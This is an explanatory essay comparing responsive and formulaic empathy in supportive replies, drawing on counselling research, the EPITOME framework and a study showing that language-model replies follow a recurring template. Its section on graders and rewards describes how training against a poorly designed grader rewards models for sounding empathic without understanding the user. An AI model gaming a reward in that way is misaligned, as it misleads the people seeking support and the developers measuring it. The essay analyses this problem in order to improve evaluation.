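# Responsive and formulaic empathy: testing replies for situational specificity and exploration

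## What separates a responsive reply from a formulaic one?

In research on counselling and conversation, empathy means understanding another person's experience from their point of view and showing that understanding. People now look for it in writing from friends, strangers on support forums and chatbots built on language models. The replies they get can all be warm but differ in how much they relate to the person who wrote. Formulaic empathy is supportive language that would suit many different situations equally well. In responsive empathy, the content of the supportive language depends on what this person said and on what is still unknown about them.

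Suppose a user writes that their father entered hospice on Monday, their sister wants them to fly home, and they have no leave left at work. Three short replies are possible.

Reply A: "I'm so sorry you're going through this. It sounds incredibly hard, and whatever you're feeling right now is okay. Please be gentle with yourself."

Reply B: "Your father went into a hospice on Monday, your sister wants you to fly home, and you have no leave left. It makes complete sense that this feels like too much. How are you holding up?"

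Reply C: "I'm sorry about your father. It sounds as if being with him conflicts with keeping your job, and your sister's request means you have to choose soon. Have the hospice staff said whether he is likely to have days or months?"

Reply A would fit a divorce, a redundancy or the death of a pet equally well. Reply B looks more attentive because it mentions the hospice, the sister and the leave, but its last two sentences could follow a summary of almost any trouble. Reply C repeats fewer details, but it identifies the conflict between duty and job and asks a question whose answer would change the advice. If the staff expect death within days, the user should probably book the flight and ask the employer for emergency or unpaid leave on the way. If they expect it to be months away, the user has time to negotiate and perhaps a reason to save the trip for later.

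If the user and the father had not spoken for nine years, Reply A would need no change. Reply B would still contain nothing false, and one more clause in its summary would bring it up to date. Reply C would no longer fit, because it is written as if the user wants to be at the bedside and the job is the obstacle, when the harder question may be whether the user wants to see him at all. This counts in Reply C's favour, because only a reply based on some reading of the situation can stop fitting when the situation changes.

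The example suggests three tests:

- Specificity: if the user's situation changed in a way that matters, would the reply have to change as well?
- Exploration: does the reply seek something the user has not said, and would the answer make a difference?
- More than validation: once the statements that the user's feelings are normal, understandable or justified are gone, does anything of use remain?

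Reply A fails all three. Reply B is harder to judge because it repeats details of the situation, such as the nine years of silence. If the hospice is replaced with a burglary, Reply B no longer fits, which makes it look specific. But if the situation is changed in a way that keeps those details true, the reply still fits, which shows that it isn't specific. Some people would answer its closing question at length, but the same question could be put to anyone.

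### Felt, expressed and perceived empathy

Whether the writer of a reply cared is a separate question from whether the reply is responsive. In *The empathy cycle*, the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard (1981) divided an empathic exchange into three phases. In felt empathy, one person resonates inwardly with what another is going through. In expressed empathy, that person tries to convey the understanding, and in perceived empathy, the other person takes in that somebody has understood. The process can fail at any phase, and *The Phases and Focus of Empathy* (Barrett-Lennard, 1993) gives examples from therapy. A therapist who understands may hold back because the client is pressing anxiously on or the session ends, or the client may mishear a good response.

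A reader cannot detect felt empathy from the text alone, because a person in tears and a person pasting in a stock paragraph can send the same sentence. It is doubtful whether a language model feels anything, and a score for its reply need not settle that. Expressed empathy is in the words, so a reader with a clear definition can look for it. Perceived empathy is a reader's judgement of the words, and one can obtain it by showing someone the reply and asking.

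Ideally, the person who wrote the message would rate the reply's empathy. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) note in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* that collecting such ratings from people in distress is difficult and ethically risky. They instead scored the empathy expressed in replies, using a framework called EPITOME that covers emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations.

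Researchers disagree about how well an onlooker's rating of empathy can stand in for the rating of the person receiving it. Carl Rogers, the founder of client-centred therapy, reported in his 1975 essay *Empathic* that clients and impartial judges listening to recordings agree rather well about a therapist's empathy, while therapists judge their own poorly. He drew on a study he had published with three colleagues in 1967. Barrett-Lennard reviewed a wider set of comparisons and found that judges' ratings usually correlate only weakly with clients' own reports, and sometimes not at all. His theory predicted weak correlations, so he was not neutral, but his evidence is broader. A high score from an onlooker is therefore weak evidence that the user felt understood.

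Barrett-Lennard also defined expressed empathy more strictly than research on text can. In his view, a listener who technically mirrors back the substance of what someone said, with a manner of concern but no inner response, is not expressing empathy at all. Reply B seems to fit that description, but on his definition nobody could tell from the page whether Reply C was any better. Work on written replies therefore has to define expressed empathy by what shows in the words, regardless of what the writer feels. His objection still applies to text in one respect, which is that a paraphrase alone is weak evidence of understanding. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023), a review of therapy research, similarly distinguishes reflection as a technique from empathy as a quality of the relationship.

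### Where the tests come from

Reply B resembles a caricature of Rogers's approach that persisted for years, in which the therapist merely repeats the client's last words. By his account, the caricature grew out of his group's close study of recorded interviews, and it shocked him so much that he said almost nothing in public about empathic listening for a long time. When he returned to the subject, he emphasised how the therapist frequently checks an understanding with the client and lets the client's response guide the next attempt.

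His example is also about a father. A man in a group has been making vaguely negative remarks about his father, and the facilitator suggests that he might be angry. The man doesn't think so. The facilitator then asks if he might be dissatisfied, and he says perhaps, without much conviction. When the facilitator suggests disappointment, the man answers "That's it!" and says he has been disappointed since he was a boy. The first two guesses missed, but the exchange worked because each guess was definite enough for the man to compare with what he felt. Nobody could correct Reply A this way because it doesn't contain a guess.

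A responder can check their understanding without asking a question. Wilkins, writing on person-centred therapy (the later name for Rogers's approach), says that most of the therapist's responses carry an implicit "have I got that right?" and that literal questions are not among the approach's main tools. The exploration test therefore cannot consist of counting question marks. The middle sentence of Reply C is a statement, but its "it sounds as if" invites correction. *Relational Empathy*, a more recent review, similarly defines empathy as continuing curiosity together with the use of the other person's feedback, and does not require the first guess to be accurate.

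In the 1960s the psychologists Charles Truax and Robert Carkhuff turned Rogers's idea into a scale for rating accurate empathy. It originally had nine levels, which Carkhuff later cut to five. At the lowest level, in the wording Rogers reproduces, the therapist seems unaware of even the client's most conspicuous feelings, and may be bored or busy giving advice. At the eighth, the therapist interprets all the feelings the client acknowledges, voices meanings the client is scarcely aware of, does so tentatively, and changes a response partway through after a mistake. According to the short guide *Observer Ratings*, raters decide whether the content of a response detracts from what the client said, is interchangeable with it, or adds to it.

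That wording fits the hospice replies closely. Reply B is interchangeable with the user's message, Reply C adds to it, and Reply A arguably detracts because it doesn't mention the hospice, the sister or the leave. The requirement that a reply do more than validate comes from this distinction but treats advice differently. The lowest level of the scale includes therapists who hand out advice, which makes sense for therapy. But someone with a flight to book and no leave may want advice, so practical help can count as going beyond validation even where it would score low on a therapist's scale.

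Reis (2007), in *The ripening of relationship science*, proposed perceived partner responsiveness as an organising idea for research on close relationships. The term refers to a person's belief that their partner is aware of, sensitive to and supportive of them. The idea grew out of a model of intimacy that Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver published in 1988. They argued that disclosing something personal does not create closeness by itself, because much depends on how the listener responds, and that a good response leaves the speaker feeling understood, validated and cared for. Validation in their sense means that the partner sees value and meaning in who the person is and what they hope for, which is broader than telling people that their feelings are normal. A reply that only validates still leaves out understanding, which is the part that depends most on the details.

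Reis adds that some details matter more than others. Knowing that a partner respects how you are raising your children matters more than knowing that they admire your passion for sushi. By that standard, Reply B repeats the facts of the week but misses what is at stake in them, which is what kind of son or daughter the user wants to be. Reis also reports that, in studies of married couples, one spouse's regard made the other happier only to the extent that the other perceived it. These findings are about lasting relationships between people who know each other, so applying them to a single reply from a program is an assumption, though a reasonable one to start from.

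Research on therapy offers a closer parallel to the specificity test. *Interpersonal Competencies*, an article on training therapists, discusses what William Stiles and colleagues called appropriate responsiveness, the ability to do the client the most good by adjusting responses to the current state of the client and the interaction. On this view, whether a sentence is responsive depends on when and to whom it is said. "Please be gentle with yourself" might be exactly right for a user who had just said that guilt had kept them awake for three days.

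### Graders and rewards

A person can apply the three tests to a handful of replies, but researchers need a grader to test thousands. A grader is any procedure that scores replies automatically. One kind is a trained classifier, a program fitted to examples that people have labelled. Zhang used one in *Supportive Counseling Skills and Outcomes* to measure empathy, open questions and reflections in 845,953 therapist statements from 2,974 sessions at a university counselling centre. A reward model is similar but usually learns from people's choices between pairs of replies, and it outputs a single number. A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model that scores a reply, normally using the user's message and written criteria.

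Any of these scores can also serve as a reward, a score that training pushes a model to increase. The model writes several replies to a message, the grader scores each one, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. The scores are the only guidance this training gives the model about empathy, so over many repetitions, any feature that reliably raises them will tend to become more common, whether or not it helps anyone.

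Let x be the user's message and y the reply, and suppose that the grader's score is a(y) + b(x, y). The term a(y) covers features of the reply alone, such as expressions of sorrow, a gentle tone, or a question at the end. The term b(x, y) covers how well the reply fits the message. If b is zero, the same reply scores highest for every message, and training that succeeds completely will produce formulaic empathy in the strict sense. If b is positive but mostly measures shared vocabulary, the best strategy is to put the user's own words in front of the same stock sentences, as in Reply B. Training favors Reply C only if b depends on whether the reply has found what matters.

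There is evidence that even trained human raters can come close to the case where b is zero. In *Counsellor Communication Style as a Determinant of Rater-Perceived Empathy*, Rennie, Burke and Toukmanian had four raters score recorded interviews by 64 counsellors, most of them students, on Carkhuff's version of the empathy scale. The raters scored each counsellor on one segment with the client audible and one with the client's words erased. When both versions came from the same stretch of interview, the two sets of scores correlated at .61. The raters' pooled scores had reliabilities of .65 and .69, so even two measures of exactly the same thing would correlate at only about .67. Removing the client's words therefore made very little difference to the scores. Truax had obtained a correlation of .68 in a smaller study in 1966.

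Rennie and colleagues then looked for what the raters had been responding to. Six features of the counsellor's wording and voice predicted the scores equally well whether or not the raters could hear the client (the multiple correlation was .56 both times). The strongest predictor was the use of open invitations to talk. Raters could therefore give a counsellor credit for the form of an exploratory remark without knowing what the client had said.

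The result is limited because the raters agreed poorly, with an average correlation of .32 between pairs, and because all the clients had a similar problem, a difficulty with an important person in their life. A listener could therefore guess the situation, and a counsellor's good paraphrase would reveal more of it. Rogers welcomed an earlier finding of this type, from 1953. He reasoned that if one can infer the level of empathy from the therapist's words alone, the therapist must be the one supplying it. That may be true of therapists, who were at least listening to a real client, but it is not reassuring about a model in training, which can learn directly to sound like a good listener.

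The labels that automatic graders learn from may be skewed the same way. *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2022) sorted 48 papers on empathy in language technology by how they evaluated it. Nineteen used a single label or rating for emotional empathy only, and another eight used a single rating without specifying what it covered. Eight had separate items for emotion and for understanding. A grader built on a single rating of warmth cannot prefer Reply C to Reply A. Language models are known to answer distress with a template, a recurring order of functions such as paraphrase, validation and advice, and this is at least what one would expect from rewards based on such a rating.

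Risk also favors formulaic replies. If a grader always gives Reply A a 3 out of 5, and gives a specific reading like Reply C's a 5 when it is right and a 1 when it is wrong, the specific reply has the higher expected score only if the model's reading is right more than half the time. A model that is often unsure will score better by offering condolences. Rogers's facilitator avoided this problem because the man could answer him, so two wrong guesses did no harm once the third was right. A grader that scores one reply at a time scores it without the person's answer. Unless the grader is designed to give credit for good questions, Reply C gets no more credit for asking about days or months than Reply B gets for "How are you holding up?"

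## How does the EPITOME framework divide empathy into warmth, interpretation and exploration?

A grader can't reward good questions without a definition of a good question, and research on empathy in language technology often leaves such criteria undefined. In their review of 48 papers, Lahnala and colleagues found that 28 did not clearly define empathy. Eight gave no definition, ten left readers to guess one from the task or the system's design, and ten gave vague descriptions or confused empathy with a related concept such as sympathy. A common description was understanding the user's emotion and responding appropriately, with no explanation of what an appropriate response would be. If two such papers both report a more empathetic system, readers can't tell whether they measured the same thing.

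The reviewers counted the EPITOME paper among the eight with a thorough definition of empathy grounded in psychology. Sharma and colleagues developed the framework with clinical psychologists for online forums where one person posts about their mental health and another replies later. Older scales suited long, in-person conversations, where a rater could also use tone of voice. Truax and Carkhuff's scale dealt only with communicating an understanding of the client, while most earlier work in language technology treated empathy as warmth and compassion. EPITOME includes both understanding and warmth, as well as asking questions.

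### Three mechanisms at three levels

The framework divides empathy into three mechanisms. In an emotional reaction, the supporter expresses warmth, compassion or concern. In an interpretation, the supporter communicates an understanding of feelings or experiences inferred from the post. In an exploration, the supporter tries to find out about feelings or experiences that the post doesn't state. Annotators score each mechanism separately, with 0 for absent, 1 for weak and 2 for strong, so a reply's total can range from 0 to 6. The paper's example replies all respond to the same post, "I am about to have an anxiety attack".

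| Mechanism | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

An emotional reaction is weak if the supporter hints at concern and strong if they name the emotion. An interpretation is weak if the supporter only claims to understand and strong if they say what they have understood. An exploration is weak if the supporter asks a generic question and strong if they name the feeling or experience they are asking about.

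The levels therefore already include part of the specificity test. "What happened?" could follow almost any unhappy post, but "Are you feeling alone right now?" contains a guess about this person and would be odd to ask someone who had just written that their whole family was in the room. Similarly, "This must be terrifying" would be a poor reply to a post about boredom.

But a formulaic reply can get full marks, because a strong score only requires the reply to say something definite, and a definite statement can still fit a great many people. The three strong examples together make "I feel really sad for you. This must be terrifying. Are you feeling alone right now?" That reply scores 6 out of 6, but it would also suit someone waiting for a biopsy result or someone whose former partner is stalking them. Elsewhere Sharma and colleagues give "That must be terrible" as a strong interpretation,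 though it would fit almost any bad news. The levels for emotional reactions have nothing to do with the situation, since "I feel really sad for you" is more explicit than "Everything will be fine" but no better fitted to an anxiety attack.

### What the annotators found

The replies came from TalkLife, a large peer-support network, and from 55 Reddit forums about mental health. Eight crowdworkers labelled 10,143 post-reply pairs, 7,062 of them from TalkLife. The researchers trained them through phone calls and feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts, and dropped two people whose early work wasn't good enough. Besides giving a level, the annotators highlighted the words that justified it, so anyone who disputes a score can see which words the score is based on. These highlights are a large part of how EPITOME addresses the complaint that empathy is undefined.

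The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It averaged 0.69 across pairs of annotators, which is respectable for a subject like empathy, compared with about 0.60 in earlier work on face-to-face therapy. This shows that the annotators mostly saw the same things in a reply, for example that it named a feeling, but they could agree on that without considering whether it was the right feeling.

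The paper's counts for the two platforms together give these shares:

| Mechanism | None | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | 56.1% | 37.9% | 6.0% |
| Interpretation | 70.8% | 2.9% | 26.3% |
| Exploration | 76.3% | 8.6% | 15.1% |

About three quarters of the replies contained no exploration. Only about one in seven emotional reactions was rated strong, compared with nine in ten interpretations. Either few people went no further than the equivalent of "I understand how you feel", or annotators seldom scored such replies as weak. In both cases, the interpretation score is close to a yes or no and gives little information about how closely an interpretation fits the person.

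Scoring the mechanisms separately reveals differences between TalkLife and Reddit supporters that a total would hide. The average totals, calculated from the same counts, are close, at 1.39 for the TalkLife replies and 1.56 for the Reddit ones. But emotional reactions contribute the most on TalkLife (0.55 points), while interpretations contribute 0.89 points on Reddit, more than half the total.

Sharma and colleagues then trained a classifier on the labels and applied it to 235,000 TalkLife exchanges about mental health. The average total was 1.09 out of 6, roughly one weak mechanism per reply. This is lower than the average from the hand labels, perhaps because the exchanges were different and a program scored them. Over three years, supporters' emotional reactions fell by 36%, while their interpretations and explorations hardly changed. A single empathy score would have shown a decline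 without showing that it came from warmth.

### Scoring the hospice replies

The scores below come from applying the definitions by hand to the three replies about the father in hospice, and some are debatable.

| Reply | Emotional reaction | Interpretation | Exploration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 or 2 | 4 or 6 |

In Reply A, the writer says outright that they are sorry. The phrase "It sounds incredibly hard" is about as definite as "That must be terrible", so it should also count as a strong interpretation, though a stricter annotator might give it a 1. The reply contains no questions.

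Reply B never states warmth, but "How are you holding up?" implies some concern. The annotators' instructions list paraphrase as a kind of interpretation, and "this feels like too much" names an inferred feeling, so a 2 for interpretation seems right. The closing question is as generic as "What happened?", so it gets a 1 for exploration.

Reply C is harder to score because of its question. An exploration is about the person's own feelings and experiences, but this question is about how long the father is likely to live. A strict annotator would score it 0. A more generous one could argue that what the hospice staff have told the user is part of the user's experience, and that the question is specific enough for a 2.

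On the strict reading, all three replies score 4, including the one that could also be sent to someone going through a divorce. The separate scores are more useful than the total because they show that Reply A has no question and that Reply B's question is generic. But the most useful question in the three replies scores at either the top or the bottom of the scale, depending on whether a prognosis counts as an experience. Anyone using EPITOME for the exploration test would have to settle that first, and probably widen the definition to include facts that good support depends on.

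### Wrong guesses, personal stories and advice

If the user and the father had not spoken for nine years, as supposed earlier, Reply C's reading of the situation would probably be wrong, but its interpretation would still score 2. Annotators following the instructions decide whether a reply communicates an understanding of the person's feelings or experiences, and then whether it does so through a conjecture, a paraphrase, or a reflection on or description of similar experiences. They don't assess whether the understanding is correct. Rogers's facilitator would have received the same score for suggesting anger as for suggesting disappointment.

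This is defensible, because the annotators had only one post and one reply, and often only the person who wrote the post could have told them whether a guess was right. But an annotator can check whether an inference contradicts the post, and EPITOME has no separate score for that. Psychologists have gone further and compared an observer's inferences with what the other person reports having thought and felt, calling the match empathic accuracy. Lahnala and colleagues knew of no work in language technology that had measured it this way.

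A story about oneself can also count as a strong interpretation, as in the paper's example, "I also have anxiety attacks at times which makes me really terrified". This makes sense on a peer-support forum, because having been through something is decent evidence of understanding it, though weaker evidence of understanding this person. "My dad was in a hospice too, and it was awful" shows that the writer knows what hospices are like but doesn't mention the job or the sister. It would also be untrue if a language model wrote it.

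A reply that only gives advice ("Try talking to friends") or only gives information scores 0 on all three mechanisms, the same as an insult. Sharma and colleagues took this rule from existing scales, and it is defensible for a measure of expressed empathy. Adding advice to an empathic reply doesn't lower its score. But a reply to the hospice message that says "Book tonight's flight and ask your manager about emergency leave from the airport" scores 0, even though almost every word depends on the user's situation, while Reply A scores 4. A low total therefore doesn't show that a reply is formulaic or useless.

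EPITOME also has no category for validation. An annotator would have to count "whatever you're feeling right now is okay" as slight warmth or ignore it. The framework can't directly show whether a reply does more than validate, although a definite interpretation or a good question would suggest that it does.

A small trial in the same paper shows that the advice rule is easy to get around. Three computer science students with no training in counselling rewrote low-scoring replies with the help of automatic feedback, and their average total rose from 0.8 to 3.0. One of the original replies told a person whose mood had changed within an hour to try mindful meditation. The student's version said that the writer had struggled with the same thing and that it was painful to hear about, then asked, "Have you considered trying meditation?" The researchers mark that question as a strong exploration,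 but it repeats the original advice in the form of a question. By their own definition it shouldn't count, because it doesn't try to find out what the person feels or has been through. The feedback had also suggested typical wording, such as "This must be terrible". The rewritten reply is kinder, and most people would probably prefer it, but the higher score doesn't show that the student understood the person any better.

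### Two other ways of dividing empathy

Welivita and Pu (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations*, classified the sentences in replies by their purpose. The replies came from conversations between crowdworkers in which one person described an emotional situation and the other had instructions to respond with empathy. An expert labelled 521 of the responders' sentences, and the researchers identified 15 intents. Questioning was the most common at 24%, followed by acknowledging at 22%. Several intents express warmth, including consoling (8%), sympathizing (5%) and expressing care or concern (2%).

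This scheme separates warmth from asking, but it is less clear about understanding. The nearest intent is acknowledging, which means accepting what the speaker said as fact, as in "That sounds like double good news". No intent covers inferring something the speaker left out. The intents also have no levels, so "What happened?" and Reply C's question are both labelled as questioning. On the other hand, the scheme avoids the question of whether a prognosis counts as an experience. Telling a story about oneself has its own label, so it can't be mistaken for an interpretation. Suggesting and advising are also separate intents, and together they account for about 7% of the sentences.

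In *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025) preferred Welivita and Pu's intents to EPITOME. Two of the researchers rated 18 empathy tasks from 1 to 5 on how detailed the definition was and how closely the labels matched it. EPITOME's three tasks averaged 3 on both, while the intents averaged 4.5 for the definition and 5 for the labels. The group's earlier review was more favorable to EPITOME. The 3 for the labels is fair, because "weak" and "strong" mean different things for different mechanisms. The 3 for the definition seems harsh, because on their scale it describes work that mentions several dimensions of empathy but leaves them abstract, whereas EPITOME defines each mechanism and gives examples. The paper also notes that Welivita and Pu did not derive their intents from any particular theory of empathy, so the high rating appears to reflect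 detailed labels more than a worked-out concept.

The researchers used the two ratings to predict how training a model on one empathy task and then on another would affect its performance. The ratings predicted this better than dataset size or text similarity did, but significant improvements were rare, and none occurred when the second task was in the group that included EPITOME. This is some evidence that definitions matter in practice, but it hardly shows which definition is right.

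EPITOME and the list of intents both describe expressed empathy. *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) studied perceived empathy by having people rate their own conversations with a language model. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company held 695 conversations about work, personal problems and everyday tasks, and rated the replies on seven dimensions. Prosocial expression, meaning concern and a wish to help, is the closest to warmth. Three dimensions cover understanding of the user's emotions, point of view and particular circumstances. Interest, meaning curiosity about the user's experiences and attention to them, covers asking. The other two are whether the response was appropriate and whether the model remembered earlier exchanges.

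In principle, this separates all three parts more finely than EPITOME does, but the users' ratings rose and fell together. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of ratings moves together, was 0.94 out of a maximum of 1 for the ratings after each conversation. The researchers say the seven items may reflect one underlying construct, and they averaged them into a single score. Users who liked a reply may have rated it higher on everything, or replies that were good in one way may have tended to be good in the others. The figures don't show which. Still, in 8.4% of the replies to which all seven dimensions applied, the user rated at least one dimension poor and another good.

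Observers seem better able to distinguish warmth from understanding when they judge a single remark. Xu and Jiang (2024), in *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialogue Responses*, had raters score individual remarks from customer-service conversations on five-point scales. Remarks that expressed sympathy averaged 3.48 for perceived sympathy, compared with 3.04 for remarks that didn't. The averages for perceived understanding were 4.01 and 3.94. Expressing sympathy thus made a remark seem more sympathetic without making the speaker seem much more understanding. However, the raters were imagining themselves as customers with a complaint, which is quite different from being in distress.

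Some employees' comments to Suh and colleagues are more pointed than their ratings. One employee had written about a conflict with a close friend and received a list of five solutions. This person said the model had shown little interest in the problem beyond the first message, and the result felt like "a general answer to what was a personal question". The researchers filed the comment under interest, but it is also a complaint about specificity. The user thought the answer was general because the model hadn't tried to find out more.

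## How formulaic are language models' empathic replies?

To find out how common general answers are, we need to compare replies to many different people and look for what recurs, because one employee's complaint can't show this. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, using 3,265 replies from six language models and 1,290 from people, all answering Reddit posts. Most of the model replies followed one template, unlike most of the human replies.

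### Ten tactics and a string of letters

The researchers broke each reply into tactics, meaning the things a supporter does with words. They took an initial list from research on empathy and social support, then revised it as three coders worked through real replies. The final list has ten tactics, seven of which appear in the template under the letters below.

| Tactic | Letter | What the writer does |
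|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | P | Restates or interprets what the person said or feels |
| Validation | V | Affirms the person's feelings or calls them normal |
| Emotional expression | X | Gives their own reaction, such as "I'm so sorry" |
| Empowerment | E | Praises the person's strength, worth or ability |
| Reappraisal | R | Offers another way of seeing the situation |
| Advice | A | Suggests something to do |
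| Information | I | Gives facts or points to resources |
| Questioning | none | Asks about feelings, experiences or circumstances |
| Assistance | none | Offers to help personally |
| Self-disclosure | none | Describes an experience of their own |

The list of tactics covers more than EPITOME. Validation and advice each have a category, and questioning includes questions about circumstances, so asking what the hospice staff have said would clearly count. "Have you considered trying meditation?", which Sharma and colleagues marked as a strong exploration, would be part question and part advice. But like Welivita and Pu's intents, the tactics have no levels, so an accurate inference and a bare repetition of the post both count as paraphrasing.

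Coders labelled phrases with at most one tactic each, so they split many ordinary sentences in two. In "It's understandable that you're feeling overwhelmed", the first three words are validation and the rest is paraphrasing. The researchers then wrote down one letter per phrase and merged identical neighbours, so six tips in a row became a single A. The resulting string, such as XPVPXP, shows the order of the tactics but not the subject, so a reply about a divorce and a reply about a video game can have the same string.

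The three coders' agreement on 100 replies was good, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed less on the strings of tactics. Turning one coder's string into another's took an average of 3.68 insertions, deletions or substitutions, and the strings averaged only 10.6 letters. Claims about the exact order of tactics in a single reply are therefore unreliable, and a template for these data has to be loose.

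### The template, symbol by symbol

Gueorguieva and colleagues described the template with regular expressions, a notation for searching text for patterns. The shortest version, Pattern 1, is `^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo replies to someone whose rage at a video game had led to self-harm, and the first few lines of the reply are enough to match all of Pattern 1.

| Symbols | Meaning | Matching part of the example |
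|---|---|---|
| `^` | The match must begin at the start of the reply | |
| `X?` | One emotional expression, or none | Says it is sorry to hear this |
| `[PV]+` | One or more phrases of paraphrasing or validation, in any order | Restates the rage and calls passion for a game understandable |
| `[XE]?` | One emotional expression or one statement of empowerment, or neither | Expresses concern |
| `[AIP]+` | One or more phrases of advice, information or paraphrasing, in any order | Restates the extreme reactions and the self-harm |

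Square brackets match any one of the enclosed letters. A question mark makes the preceding item optional, and a plus sign lets it repeat. Because paraphrasing appears in two groups, a reply can match Pattern 1 without giving any advice. The shortest matching strings have two letters. One is VP, so "It's understandable that you're feeling overwhelmed" would match by itself.

The full version, Pattern 5, adds `[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`, which describes a reply that alternates between practical content and encouragement. Shorter replies also count if they end exactly where one of the shorter patterns ends.

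The template is less strict than it sounds. Its two alternating groups together contain all seven letters, so after the right opening a reply can use those seven tactics in any order and still match. Only a question, an offer of help or a personal story can then break the match, and only if it comes before the pattern is complete.

The researchers used two measures of fit. Coverage across replies is the percentage of replies that contain a match for the pattern. Coverage within a reply is the share of the reply's letters that the match takes up, averaged over matching replies. For example, if a reply has ten letters and the pattern matches the first four, coverage within that reply is 40%. Both measures are needed because a very short pattern would match nearly every reply but describe little of each, while a very long one could describe a few replies completely and miss the rest.

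### Results from the two studies

The first study used 101 posts about relationships, family and friends, work or school, travel, and mental health. Twenty-seven freelancers with degrees in psychology or related fields wrote 290 replies. The researchers told them to write as a close friend and give the best empathic response they could. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each answered all 101 posts, for 303 replies in total. The researchers told the models to act as peer supporters and write 100 to 150 words per reply.

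The second study used 1,000 posts from seven Reddit forums. For the human replies, the researchers took the most upvoted comment of at least 100 words under each post. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 wrote 2,962 replies rather than 3,000 because a content filter blocked some of the posts sent to GPT-4o. The researchers had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, label the replies because there were too many to label by hand.

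| Writer | Replies matching Pattern 1 | Replies matching the full pattern | Coverage within matching replies (full pattern) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers | 61% | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit commenters | 12% | 6% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 88% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 | 62% | 60% | 81% |

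The last column includes only replies that matched, which is why the Reddit commenters score 90% there. If replies without a match count as zero, the full pattern accounts for 71% to 83% of the average model reply in the first study and 33% of the average freelancer reply. In the second study, the figures are 49% to 76% for the models and 6% for the commenters.

Much of the difference comes from how replies begin. Nearly nine in ten Reddit comments don't match Pattern 1, which requires only an opening of the right kind. Model replies that open this way are also more likely to follow the rest of the template. Between 92% and 99% of them match the full pattern, compared with 66% of such replies from freelancers and 55% from Reddit commenters.

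The models show the same uniformity in how often they use individual tactics. In the first study, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 paraphrased in every reply, and Qwen2.5 did so in 97%. All three models validated in at least 90% of replies and gave advice in at least 89%. The freelancers paraphrased and gave advice at similar rates (91% and 89%), but they used the less common tactics more often than the models did. For example, 17% of the freelancers' replies included a personal experience, compared with none of the models' replies.

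Few of the model replies contained questions. The rate was 5.9% for GPT-4 Turbo, 10.9% for Llama 3.1 and 0.9% for Qwen2.5 (one reply out of 101). Gueorguieva and colleagues list questioning among the tactics that people use and models almost never do. They report the same percentages for offers of help by Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 as for questions, so one pair may be a copying error. About 24% of the forum replies that Sharma and colleagues labelled by hand contained some exploration. Most of the model rates are far lower, though the posts and definitions differ.

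A typical model reply contains a reasonable mix of sympathy, understanding and advice. In the first study, the models used between 5.1 and 5.5 different tactics per reply on average, and the freelancers used 5.5. In the second, the models used 4.6 to 5.5 and the commenters 4.3. But the number varied more among human replies than among model replies. A reader would have to see many model replies to notice that the mix hardly changes.

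### Are people really more varied?

There is no single human rate to compare with the models', because the freelancers' replies matched the full pattern more than six times as often as the Reddit comments did. The freelancers had studied psychology and were writing on assignment, which may explain why they were closer to the models. Some may also have used a language model, since the researchers discarded only the obvious cases. The Reddit commenters had volunteered to answer a stranger, and 68% of them told a personal story. A story near the start of a reply prevents a match, so part of the gap in the second study comes from personal stories, which a language model couldn't honestly tell.

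The researchers also fitted the template to the model replies. They noticed how these replies tended to open, then used a search procedure and their own inspection to find patterns that covered as much of the first study's data as possible. The commenters' low score therefore shows that they don't write like language models, but they might still have a template of their own, such as a personal story followed by advice. The wider spread of tactics in human replies is better evidence of variety. However, the second study compares a thousand comments, presumably by nearly as many people, with a thousand replies from each model. One experienced counsellor might be just as predictable as one model. The freelancers wrote at least ten replies each, so their data could be used to check how predictable individual writers are.

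Testing the patterns on new posts and new models guarded against overfitting. The match rates fell from 83–90% to 60–83%, which is still high. The reason for the drop is hard to identify because the models, the posts and the labelling method all changed at once. Qwen went from the highest rate to the lowest, and the share of GPT replies containing advice dropped from 96% to 55%. These may be real differences between model generations, or they may come from the posts or the labels. Claude's labels agreed only moderately with the human coding, with an average F1 score of 0.70, where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.81 for questioning, 0.59 for validation and 0.45 for reappraisal.

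Newer models have since replaced all six. Within each model family, the older and newer versions tested used the tactics in similar proportions (correlations of 0.85 to 0.89), which suggests that the pattern can persist from one version to the next. Current models may therefore show it too, but they would have to be tested to find out.

The task may have encouraged the template too. Each model had one chance to reply, in 100 to 150 words, and any question it asked would go unanswered. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit, averaging 234 words, but asking for one complete reply still encourages a model to cover everything at once. The researchers call their results a baseline, and they didn't study the effects of personas or memory of earlier conversations.

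### Does following the template make a reply formulaic?

The three replies to the user whose father is in hospice differ in how formulaic they are. Coded by hand, Reply A is XPVA. It apologises, restates the trouble in very vague terms, validates, and advises the user to be gentle with themselves. Pattern 1 covers the whole reply. Reply B is PVP followed by a question. It matches Pattern 1, but the question keeps it from matching the full pattern. Reply C expresses sorrow, interprets the situation and asks about the prognosis, and it doesn't match even Pattern 1.

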